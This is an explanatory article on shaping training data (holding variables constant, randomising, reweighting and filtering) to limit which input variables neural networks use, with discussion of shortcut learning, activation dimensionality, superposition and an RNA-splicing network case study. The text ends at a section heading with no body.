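# Choosing training data to limit which variables a neural network can use, as a way of interpreting it

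## Limiting what a network can use by choosing its training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A developer trains it on examples, using an algorithm that changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the correct answers. The training distribution is the range of examples and the frequency of each kind. Because the algorithm scores only the match between output and answer, the network can come to use any property of the input that helps prediction, whether or not the developer had it in mind. Nobody can read the finished network's weights and tell which properties it uses.

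Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, it could make reasonably good predictions while learning very little about the disease.

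One response is to choose training data in which such a property never helps. A developer can design, filter or reweight the examples to try to ensure that only the variables that matter for the task carry information about the answer. If this works, researchers studying the network have fewer possible explanations to consider, and perhaps a simpler computation to explain.

### A classifier of shapes

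Suppose a developer wants a network to name the shape in a picture. The pictures also differ in the colour of the shape and in the background behind it. Shape is the task-relevant variable, the property that determines the correct answer. Colour and background are nuisance variables: they vary, but they should not affect the answer. If most circles in the training set happen to be red, colour predicts the answer there, and once the network relies on it colour has become a shortcut. (Many papers write "spurious feature" instead; Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that the two terms are largely synonymous.)

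In a small example of this problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer went with the category. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Telling these rules apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses kinds of inputs that the training data left out, such as a star in the top left.

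How easy a variable is to extract partly determines whether the network uses it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures from every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, then drew training sets from them, controlling which variables predicted the label. When colour and shape both predicted it perfectly, they could recover colour almost perfectly from the trained network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a picture). They recovered shape much less accurately, and in some layers less accurately than before training. In another experiment, on strings of ones and zeros, the network relied more on an easy variable that matched the label 80 per cent of the time than on a harder one that matched it 90 per cent of the time.

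Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction "availability", to distinguish it from how well a variable predicts. In their pictures of two coloured objects, the larger object was the less reliable predictor, but an image classifier still favoured it. Weakening the link between colour and shape in the training data may therefore not stop a network from using colour, as long as colour is easy to extract and still predicts something.

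A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the word has no satisfying formal definition. Findings about activations usually come from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on the activations to test whether they contain a given variable. If a probe for colour succeeds, the activations contain information about colour. Sharkey and colleagues stress that the network may not use this information, because a probe picks up any correlation. To test use, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to the activations. For example, they might change a red circle to blue and leave everything else the same. If the network's answer changes from circle to square, colour affects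 the output.

### Four operations on the data

The crudest method is to hold a nuisance variable constant. If the developer draws every shape in grey on a white background, colour cannot predict anything because it never changes. Experimenters control their conditions for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, though they seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which rats can barely see. The rats lost this ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The drawback of holding colour constant is that training does not directly constrain how the network responds to a red circle. The network has never processed one, so its answer may depend on its architecture and initial weights.

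Randomising a variable keeps its variation in the data but makes it useless as a clue to the answer. The developer picks each colour at random, independently of the shape, so that red circles are as common as red squares. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the result the nuisance-randomised distribution. In their illustration, cows and penguins are equally likely to appear on grass or on snow. The network is trained on every colour, and it scores worse if colour alone changes its answer.

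Puli and colleagues describe how a network can still depend on colour after randomising. Colour by itself no longer predicts shape, but a quantity that mixes the two still can. If squares cover more of the picture than circles, and red is darker than yellow, then total brightness depends on both shape and colour. Brightness carries some information about shape, but a network that uses it also makes its predictions depend on colour. Their formal example is x₁ = y − z + noise, where y is the label and z the nuisance. Even when z is independent of y, x₁ correlates with y. If the relation between nuisance and label later changes, so does the relation between x₁ and the label, and the network can then do worse than guessing without looking at the input.

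Often nobody can redraw the pictures. Reweighting takes the collected set as it is and changes how much each example counts in training. Puli and colleagues give each example the weight p(y) / p(y | z), the overall share of its label divided by the share of that label among examples with the same nuisance value. Take 1,000 pictures, half of them circles and half squares, in which 90 per cent of the circles are red and 90 per cent of the squares are blue:

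| Picture | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| Blue circle | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| Red square | 50 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 250 |
| Blue square | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |

After weighting, colour no longer predicts shape. But each red square now counts nine times as much as each red circle, so the 50 red squares carry a quarter of the total weight, and any oddities in them are amplified too. Weighting would not work if the set contained no red squares.

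Filtering discards the examples that contain the unwanted variable. If some pictures show the shape on a chessboard, and chessboards tend to appear with squares, the developer removes every picture with a chessboard. Filtering suits text, which can't be repainted the way a picture can. It works only if the filter catches the relevant examples and the remaining data contains no proxy for the variable. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to favour men. Removing applicants' names would not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women college.

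All four operations start from a variable that the developer can name, whereas *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) starts from a desired internal structure and derives the training data from it. Wang and Murfet call this the "dual" of interpretability. They estimate how much each indicator of internal structure changes when the training data are weighted slightly more towards particular examples. They collect these estimates in a matrix χ, so that dμ = χ dh, where dh is the change in the data and dμ is the change in structure. Inverting this relation gives the smallest reweighting for a desired change. In a small language model (3 million parameters), they used this method to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by finding what followed it the last time. The algebra also shows that some changes in structure correspond to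 no available reweighting.

### Changing the architecture or examining the finished network

A developer can also restrict the network itself. A convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position in a picture, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that this design would have blocked the location shortcut with the stars and moons, even with the same training data. Other architectures are meant to make the network easier to interpret. A concept bottleneck model first computes values for human-understandable concepts, which for a shape classifier might include "corners" and "curved edge", and then bases its predictions on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to a language model with over a hundred thousand concepts. Another design forces most of the weights to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025),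 the circuits that suffice to perform simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in these networks than in ordinary models of comparable pretraining loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be explained individually.

Researchers disagree about whether such designs reduce performance. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that they typically do worse than black-box models on large, complex tasks. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) describes the trade-off as an artefact of model design and presents interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones, though this doesn't show how they would compare with the largest systems. Whether or not performance suffers, the architecture restricts the form of the computation but doesn't remove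 correlations from the data, so a bottleneck model trained on red circles could still compute its value for "curved edge" from the colour.

The remaining approach applies external tools to a finished network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-hoc analysis. It reserves "intrinsic" for models whose interpretable parts are part of the computation, so that changing them has a direct effect on the output. The great practical advantage of post-hoc analysis is that it works on networks someone else has already trained.

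It can also struggle with questions that sound simple, such as whether a network relies more on texture or on shape. For years many researchers held that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture. The evidence came from composite pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that these pictures force a choice between two cues and also spread the texture over the background. They suppressed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28 per cent when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. This disagreement concerns one of the most closely studied families of networks. *On Measuring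 Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is distributed throughout the network, with different layers playing different parts, so there is no obvious place to look for it.

Researchers who plant misleading correlations in training data can check an inspection method's findings against what they planted. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes such a test with five correlations in audio data. Four of them became shortcuts. The inspection method described three of these clearly and the fourth vaguely, reporting a continuous sound when the planted cue was wind. The fifth correlation never became a shortcut, so a developer who had examined only the data would have wrongly expected the network to use it.

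### Restricted use and easier understanding

If a developer draws every training shape in a random colour, the claim that this limited which variables the network uses needs separate evidence from the claim that the limit made the network easier to understand.

Evidence about which variables a network uses has to come from interventions and out-of-distribution tests on the trained network. Geirhos and colleagues warn that "data alone rarely constrains a model sufficiently". Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name one of three variables while the other two varied independently of the label. Probes recovered the irrelevant variables, such as colour, less well than from an untrained network, but still better than chance. A probe cannot show whether this remaining information affected the networks' answers.

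Understanding has to be measured separately. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. Restricting the data may help, mainly because a network has fewer independent variables to represent when fewer of its inputs vary. But the network that took the colour shortcut might be the easiest of all to explain, because it averages the red in the picture and compares the result with a threshold. A network that can't use colour has to find edges and corners, which takes more computation and probably a longer description. Hermann and Lampinen also found that internal representations were more alike across training runs when the task was easy than when it was hard. The similarity was 0.62 between two networks trained on shape, the easier task, and 0.41 between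 two trained on texture. An explanation of one texture network may therefore apply less well to another.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) comes closest to testing the second claim with behaviour held fixed. It covers 61 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test methods for detecting it. When the behaviour, its strength and the training method were the same, changing how the training data was generated substantially changed how interpretable the models were. Models trained on synthetic data were consistently harder to interpret than those trained on data from outside sources. This is a concern for data design, whose most tightly controlled datasets are synthetic, although the finding may not carry over from regenerated text for a language model to images of grey circles on a white background.

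## Why fewer varying inputs can make a network simpler

The argument for restricting the data starts from the number of variables that determine each input. Suppose a developer generates pictures of a grey circle on a white background and varies only the circle's horizontal position, vertical position and size. These three numbers determine every pixel, even if each picture has 10,000 of them. They also determine every activation in a network that processes the pictures, however many neurons each layer has.

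Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the variables that generate a picture x = g(z), and let h = f(x) be the activations of one layer. If g and f are both smooth, then h = f(g(z)) is a smooth function of d numbers, and the activations lie on a surface with at most d dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to specify a point on that surface. It can be smaller than d, for example when a layer discards the circle's size and keeps only its position. Extra neurons can't raise it above d, because each one computes another function of the same d numbers. Holding one variable constant lowers the limit to d − 1.

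Smoothness matters because a curve that is merely continuous can fill a whole square. Most networks are smooth enough. The common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink but no jump, and a kink can't add a dimension. Noise is a bigger problem, because if the developer adds random speckle to the background, every speckled pixel counts as another variable. For photographs collected from the web, nobody knows what d is.

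### How one variable spreads over many directions

A surface with few intrinsic dimensions can curve through many linear dimensions. For example, if two neurons compute cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the angle by which a shape is rotated, the activations trace a circle as the shape turns. One number locates any point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but no straight line contains it, so its linear dimension is 2. If two more neurons compute cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the loop spans four linear dimensions, and adding cos 3θ and sin 3θ brings the total to six. Neurons that each respond to a narrow range of angles produce loops of this kind. Linear dimension matters for interpretation because probes and many other tools are used to find straight directions in the activations.

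The participation ratio measures how many linear directions carry the variance of a set of activations. A researcher computes the covariance matrix of the activations and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which are the variances along perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is then

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

With the same total variance spread over three directions in different ways, it takes these values:

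| Eigenvalues | Calculation | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 36 / 36 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 36 / 18 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 36 / 12 | 3 |

The loop (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) has variance ½ in each coordinate, so its ratio is 2² / 1 = 4, even though only one variable, θ, changes.

*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) compares such measures on recurrent networks, which update their activations step by step over time. In one task, a network with 256 recurrent units had to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its activity should have two dimensions, corresponding to the time within the trial and the angle of the response. The researchers' own method, which estimates dimension within small neighbourhoods where a curved surface is nearly flat, gave 2.35. A linear method, which counts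 the directions with more variance than shuffled data would have, gave 7. The activity formed a cone that tilted into several further directions.

The participation ratio can also be too low, because it gives little weight to a direction with small variance, even if the output depends on it. In that network, a single direction, roughly aligned with time, carried 64 per cent of the variance, and on this kind of task the ratio could be close to 1.

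Fadanni and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 tasks. Across the simplest family of tasks, their estimates of intrinsic dimension stayed between 2.2 and 2.6, while their counts of linear directions ranged from 3 to 11 depending on the task and the training run. When a task required the network to remember one stimulus angle while waiting for a second, the intrinsic estimate usually rose to between 3.5 and 4. This is decent evidence that the variables in a task largely set the intrinsic dimension. The spread of activity over linear directions also depends on the individual network.

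### A bound on linear dimension

Neuroscientists noticed the same pattern in brains. When they recorded a hundred neurons during a laboratory task, a handful of linear directions would account for most of the activity. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, proposed that the tasks were responsible. They defined a quantity called neuronal task complexity (NTC) and derived that it limits the dimension of the activity, however many neurons an experimenter records.

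Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, set out the reasoning with a monkey that reaches for a target. The reach lasts a time T, about 600 milliseconds. The pattern of activity across neurons needs a time τ to change appreciably, so its path can bend into a new dimension only about T/τ times before the reach ends. Their proof supplies the constant, which makes the limit √(2/π) × T/τ. If the monkey reaches in all directions, the angle adds a second factor of the same form, the full circle 2π divided by the change in angle, Δ, that produces an appreciably different pattern. For a task with K variables,

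NTC = C × (L₁ × … × L_K) / (ℓ₁ × … × ℓ_K),

where L_k is the range of the k-th variable, ℓ_k is how far that variable must move before the activity changes appreciably, and C is a constant. The bound is D ≤ min(M, NTC), where D is the participation ratio and M the number of recorded neurons. The researchers derived it for activity averaged over many repetitions of each movement.

They tested it on two monkeys that reached towards eight targets:

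| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimension | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Discarding a third or even two thirds of monkey H's neurons left the dimension almost unchanged. Restricting the analysis to shorter stretches of movement lowered the dimension in line with the bound. Holding a variable constant can also lower the bound. If monkey H reached in only one direction and τ stayed the same, the formula would lose its factor for angle and the bound would fall from 10.5 to about 3.8.

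In this formula, the developer controls the ranges L_k by choosing the data, and can remove a variable altogether, but the lengths ℓ_k depend on the trained network. A network whose responses change sharply with tiny changes in angle could spread one variable over dozens of directions. So restricting the data reliably lowers the linear dimension only if the network's responses stay reasonably smooth.

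Activity can also have far fewer dimensions than a limit of this kind allows. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* calculates a rougher limit for walking by dividing the length of a gait cycle (942 milliseconds) by the width of the filter that smooths the recordings (128 milliseconds). This gives a limit of 7.4 dimensions, and the measured activity had 2 to 4. In such a case, the simplicity of the task doesn't fully explain the low dimension.

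A small set of test inputs can make any system look simple. With P separate stimuli, Gao and colleagues' bound on dimension is P. Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed recordings from about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and found a linear dimension of about 1,200 when the mouse saw 2,800 photographs, but about 28 when it saw 32. A researcher who measures a network's activations on a few dozen pictures may therefore find a low dimension only because the test set is small. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* finds that the participation ratio also depends strongly on how many neurons an experimenter records, unless the experimenter extrapolates. Researchers can avoid this problem in an artificial network, where they can record every neuron.

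One result in the mouse data doesn't fit the simple argument well. The mouse also saw 32 striped patterns that differed only in direction, a single variable, yet the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 12. The estimate could be inflated because activity varies between presentations of the same pattern, or because 32 widely spaced directions may be too few to reveal a smooth loop. Still, the result shows that a measured dimension can be far from the number of variables the experimenter changed.

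### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers usually count features rather than independent variables. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features, and credits Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* with showing that this happens in small networks.

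For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features, "red", "striped" and "round", by giving each a direction of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If an object is only red, the reading for "red" is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become 0, so all three readings are correct. If it is red and striped, the readings for both are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half what they should be. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

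Now suppose the developer removes striped objects from the data. The network needs only two directions, which can be perpendicular, so the readings for "red" and "round" are both 1 even when the two features occur together. Restricting the data should therefore reduce superposition. If the remaining features also occur together more often, interference reduces accuracy more, so training is more likely to separate them.

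Fewer variables don't always mean fewer features, though. A layer could represent one angle with fifty features, each for a narrow range of angles, and pack them into ten neurons. Even without superposition, features don't necessarily have their own neurons. "Red" could have the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "round" the direction (0.7, −0.7), so that both neurons respond to both features. This kind of distributed representation also occurs in the brain. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of the supposed "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

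The usual account of superposition also assumes that features occur independently, which is seldom true of real data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied networks that encode which words occur in pieces of internet text. They found that the usual account, in which interference is something to minimise and filter out, is incomplete when words are correlated. Features clustered by meaning and also formed circular arrangements, both of which researchers have observed in real language models. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, made such arrangements more common. Filtering text reduces the number of features, but it also changes which of the remaining words occur together, and so perhaps how the network arranges them.

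### What training does with a constant, correlated or random input

The dimension argument describes a network's activations on a given set of inputs. It does not predict the weights that training will produce, and those weights determine how the network behaves when the inputs change.

The smallest useful example has two weights. The inputs are x₁, which is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and x₂, which represents colour. The network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct output is x₁. Squares and circles are equally common. Training minimises the average squared error. At each step, gradient descent changes each weight by an amount proportional to the error multiplied by that weight's input.

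| Colour in training | Average squared error | Weights with zero error | Result from a start of (0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ always 0 | (w₁ − 1)² | w₁ = 1, any w₂ | (1, 0.6) |
| x₂ always equal to x₁ | (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² | any pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 | (0.2, 0.8) |
| x₂ = ±1 at random | (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² | (1, 0) only | (1, 0) |

When x₂ is always 0, every update to w₂ is also 0, so the weight keeps its initial value of 0.6. The network makes no errors in training and colour does not affect its outputs, but it has not learned to ignore colour, because that input never varied. If x₂ later becomes 1, the output is 1.6 for a square and −0.4 for a circle, each wrong by 0.6. The signs still identify both shapes correctly. With an initial weight of 1.2, however, the circle's output would be +0.2, and its sign would wrongly indicate a square.

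Holding x₂ at a constant other than 0 causes a similar problem. Suppose x₂ is always 1 and the network has a bias b, a number it adds to every output. Training then only pushes w₂ + b towards 0. If w₂ starts at 0.6 and b at 0, training changes both by the same amount, and they end at 0.3 and −0.3. The output is then wrong by 0.3 when x₂ is 0. Weight decay reduces the leftover weight, but slowly. When x₂ is always 0, for example, a decay of 0.01 per cent a step shrinks w₂ from 0.6 to about 0.22 after 10,000 steps.

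If colour always matches shape, the data can't distinguish the two. Gradient descent from zero gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), because both weights receive the same updates, while the starting weights in the table lead to (0.2, 0.8). Both networks fit the training data perfectly. If the colours then swap, so that x₂ = −x₁, the first network outputs 0 for everything and the second gets every shape wrong.

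A few exceptions to the correlation make w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 the only perfect solution, but in practice they may not be enough to make the network learn it. When x₂ matches x₁ in 90 per cent of examples, the sum of the weights approaches its correct value nine times as fast as their difference does. A network trained from zero therefore spends some time near (0.5, 0.5), and if the developer stops training early, the network will still use colour.

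Random colour removes the ambiguity because any nonzero w₂ then adds w₂² to the average error, so training drives w₂ from 0.6 to 0. Shine, Li and colleagues found a loose parallel in a two-hidden-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits (*Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, 2021). Early in training, the weights that changed most came from the pixels that carried the most information about the digit (a correlation of 0.965). They did not compare constant pixels with random ones, so the result supports only the general point that training concentrates on informative inputs.

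Holding colour constant gives the activations one fewer variable to depend on, but only while the colour stays constant. A researcher who measured the dimension on training pictures would find a low dimension for the network with w₂ = 0.6 and miss how it responds to a new colour. Randomising colour leaves the inputs as varied as before, so the limit on dimension doesn't fall. Instead, training pushes the network to remove colour from its output.

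A network with more layers may remove colour only at the end. Suppose one hidden neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₂, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The output is always x₁ and the error is zero, yet both hidden neurons respond to colour. Randomising alone can't rule this out, which may be one reason Hermann and Lampinen could still recover irrelevant variables from their trained networks.

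### How the data shapes a learned direction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give an exact theory for a network with the same two variables, shape and colour. They ask whether the network represents shape in the same way for both colours. The vector from the average activation for red circles to the average activation for red squares gives one direction for shape, and the corresponding vector for blue objects gives another. They call the cosine of the angle between these directions abstraction, written α. It is 1 when the two directions are the same.

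This matters for interpretation because researchers often train a probe on some examples and use it on others. Yang and colleagues show that a shape probe trained on red objects makes fewer errors on blue ones as α rises. For instance, if the blue circles and squares are four standard deviations apart along the probe's direction when α = 1, the probe misclassifies about 2 per cent of them. If α falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, it misclassifies about 16 per cent.

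What lowers α is an interaction between the variables, a component that separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. Let ν be the strength of this component relative to that of shape, with ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the target outputs. In a two-layer network without nonlinear units, training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

With ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, α is about 0.82. If the labels contain no interaction, ν_y is 0 and α is 1 whatever the inputs look like, so clean labels would be enough for such a network.

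ReLU networks behave differently. In the theory, which assumes an infinitely wide ReLU layer, clean labels guarantee perfect alignment only when the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape component. When the interaction is stronger, α falls, and in the extreme case the two shape directions point opposite ways. The geometry of the inputs matters more in these networks, and the geometry of the targets matters less, which is a reason to redesign the pictures rather than only clean the labels.

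Yang and colleagues tested some of their predictions on small convolutional networks, using computer-generated pictures of coloured objects. Shape and colour defined the classes, while the nuisance variables (floor colour, wall colour, size and orientation) varied at random. As the theory predicts, final α was higher in deeper networks, and peak α was lower when the initial weights were larger. But in one of these networks α levelled off well below 1, so randomising the nuisance variables didn't produce a single shape direction that worked equally well for every colour.

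### Low dimension and understanding

A network with one input variable can still be impossible to summarise. Suppose its input is a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and its training labels are arbitrary. The activations lie along a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is at most 1, but a full description of what the network learned is a table with 1,000 entries. Gao and colleagues note that a random smooth surface, with no structure beyond its smoothness, reaches the maximum dimension their bound allows. A measured dimension close to the bound is therefore consistent with both an organised computation and a random curve. They conclude that the monkeys' motor activity was about as complex as the task and its own smoothness allowed, even though it had far fewer dimensions than there were neurons.

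Simple tasks may hide the computation that researchers want to understand. *How the brain might work* (2017) warns that low-dimensional signals in the brain may be an artefact of overly simple tasks, many of which need only trivial transformations of the sensory input. An essay in The Transmitter also treats low dimensionality as the expected result of constrained laboratory tasks. Similarly, the activity of a network trained on grey circles may be easy to plot because the network has so little to do, and explaining that activity might not help researchers understand a network that handles photographs.

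Low dimension may also reduce performance. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, examined 568 layers from image networks with different training tasks and data. They estimated each layer's effective dimension from the eigenvalues of its activations on 10,000 photographs. They then fitted a linear model to predict responses in a monkey's high-level visual cortex from the layer's activations, and tested it on new pictures. Layers with higher dimension predicted the responses better. This held even when the same layer was compared across models, so depth and the number of neurons don't explain it.

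Higher-dimensional layers were also better at learning new categories. Elmoznino and Bonner tested this by keeping the trained networks fixed and assigning pictures from 50 categories that had not appeared in training to the category with the nearest average activation. They also found that networks trained on varied natural images tended to have higher dimension than those trained only on indoor scenes. Restricting the data may therefore make a network easier to describe but less useful outside its original task. Elmoznino and Bonner suggest that low-dimensional representations may still be best for a fixed, specialised task. Developers can also restrict the data most easily for such a task.

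Their result is limited as evidence against data restriction, because it is a trend across models rather than an experiment that removed one variable at a time, and because a model that predicts brain activity well isn't necessarily easy to interpret. Their simulations suggest that a high-dimensional model is more likely to contain whatever directions a brain area uses, even if the brain's activity is low-dimensional. They also discuss a preprint that found no such correlation across trained networks with more varied architectures. They attribute the difference partly to the architectures, which can change the eigenvalues for reasons unrelated to learning, and partly to a different way of calculating dimension. If they are right, a developer who wants to know whether restricted data has simplified a network should compare it with another network of the same architecture, using the same test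 pictures.

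## Holding all but one region constant in an RNA-splicing network

Natural genes differ from one another along their whole length, so biologists who train networks on them have little control over what varies. In *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023) made their own data, varying one short region and keeping everything that mattered around it the same. They also trained several kinds of network on these data, which gives some idea of how much controlled data can aid interpretation without any contribution from the architecture.

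To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide (A, C, G and U). The copy consists of segments called exons, separated by segments called introns. RNA splicing removes the introns and joins the exons. Sometimes the cell also leaves out an exon and joins its two neighbours, which is called exon skipping.

A cell may include an exon in some copies and skip it in others, so researchers measure the proportion that include it. They call this percent spliced in (PSI), although it usually runs from 0 to 1:

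PSI = inclusion reads / (inclusion reads + skipping reads).

If sequencing finds 30 copies with the exon and 90 without it, PSI is 0.25.

Short sequences called splice sites mark the ends of each exon, but the sequence inside the exon also affects splicing. Liao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which almost any single-nucleotide change along an exon could alter splicing dramatically. They wanted to know how an exon's sequence determines whether the cell includes it.

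Natural exons are poorly suited to answering this. The genome has a limited number of them, and each has its own splice sites, introns and promoter (the sequence that starts the copying of DNA into RNA), all of which can influence splicing. Many exons also encode protein, which constrains their sequence for reasons unrelated to splicing. A pattern that a network learns from natural exons may therefore reflect the surrounding sequences or the constraints of encoding protein.

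### Random exons in a fixed background

Liao and colleagues started from a small artificial gene with three exons and replaced the middle one with 70 random nucleotides. They made over 300,000 versions, called reporters, with the same introns, splice sites and outer exons, except for a 20-nucleotide barcode at the end of the third exon. The barcode let them identify a copy's middle exon even after splicing had removed it.

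Liao and colleagues put the pool of reporters into HeLa cells, a human cell line, and sequenced the resulting RNA a day later. They did this three times and combined the results. They discarded barcodes with fewer than 60 reads, and those for which ordinary inclusion and skipping made up less than 80 per cent of reads. The data therefore leave out exons that often caused the cell to splice in unexpected places. They used 80 per cent of the remaining exons for training and the rest for testing.

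The researchers held the exon's surroundings constant and randomised the exon itself. Because they drew the nucleotides at random, the one at position 10 doesn't predict the one at position 50, though it might in a natural exon. They also chose weak splice sites. With strong ones, the cell might have included nearly every exon, whatever its sequence.

Even with everything else fixed, there are 4⁷⁰ possible exons, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², and 300,000 examples are a negligible fraction of them. But the examples cover short patterns well. Each of the 4,096 possible six-nucleotide sequences occurs about 4,800 times across the 300,000 exons, and about 73 times at any given position. Even some long patterns are common enough to study. About 4 per cent of random exons, or more than 12,000 of the 300,000, should contain a run of at least 20 nucleotides without a G. A network can learn from data this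 sparse if splicing depends mainly on local patterns, and the researchers built that assumption into their network.

### Adding and subtracting strengths

RNA can fold back on itself, because G pairs with C and A pairs with U. Liao and colleagues calculated each exon's likely folding with an existing program and gave it to the network as an extra input, so the network didn't have to learn how RNA folds. It has two kinds of filter, or pattern detector:

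| Filter | Length in nucleotides | Input | Number for inclusion | Number for skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 6 | Nucleotides | 20 | 20 |
| Structure | 30 | Nucleotides and predicted folding | 8 | 8 |

A sequence filter has a weight for each possible nucleotide at each of its six places. The network slides it along the exon and, at every position, adds up the weights for the nucleotides there. It then adds a position term, so a pattern can count for more near one end of the exon than in the middle. It applies the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), to the total to get the filter's strength at that position. Softplus turns −5 into 0.007 and 5 into 5.007.

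The prediction is

PSI = T(B + S_inclusion − S_skipping),

where S_inclusion and S_skipping are the total strengths of the two groups of filters, B is a basal strength that is the same for every exon, and T is a learned curve that converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. T is itself a small neural network, but since it takes one number and returns one number, anyone can plot it.

These restrictions make the network readable. Softplus never returns a negative number, so a skipping filter can only count towards skipping. Because strengths add, removing a pattern with a skipping strength of 3 raises the total by 3, whatever the other filters detect. The effect on PSI still depends on the rest of the exon, because T flattens out near 0 and 1. *Inside an interpretable-by-design machine learning model*, an interactive article about the network by Aragao, Zhu and colleagues, compares two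 exons with very different patterns. Both had a total of −13.9 and a predicted PSI of 0.15, and a reader can see which patterns produced each total.

The architecture still didn't determine which filters would learn the short patterns. A 30-nucleotide filter also receives the sequence, so it could learn a six-nucleotide pattern as well as a short filter could. Accuracy alone doesn't determine this either, as in the two-weight example, where any pair of weights with the right sum gave zero error. Liao and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by training the short filters alone, then adding the long ones, and only then replacing a simple S-shaped curve with the more flexible T.

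They also penalised total strength, to encourage the network to use few filters, and penalised abrupt changes in the position terms. Among the settings that were accurate and sparse enough, they chose the one with the heaviest penalty on abrupt changes, so they selected the final network partly for being easy to read.

After training, Aragao and colleagues grouped sequence filters that responded similarly across the dataset and kept the strongest in each group. They counted 20 features, 9 for inclusion and 11 for skipping, whereas earlier research had suggested that splicing depends on combinations of hundreds. The exact count depends on how finely one groups the filters, but 20 is few enough for a person to check.

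Biologists already knew many of the features. Inclusion filters matched the binding sites of SR proteins, which promote inclusion, and skipping filters matched those of hnRNP proteins, which promote skipping. The researchers had fixed the filters' lengths but not their sequences, so these matches are good evidence that the network had learned something about the cell. The network also assigned each pattern a strength, which earlier work had not established.

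### Testing two new features by mutation

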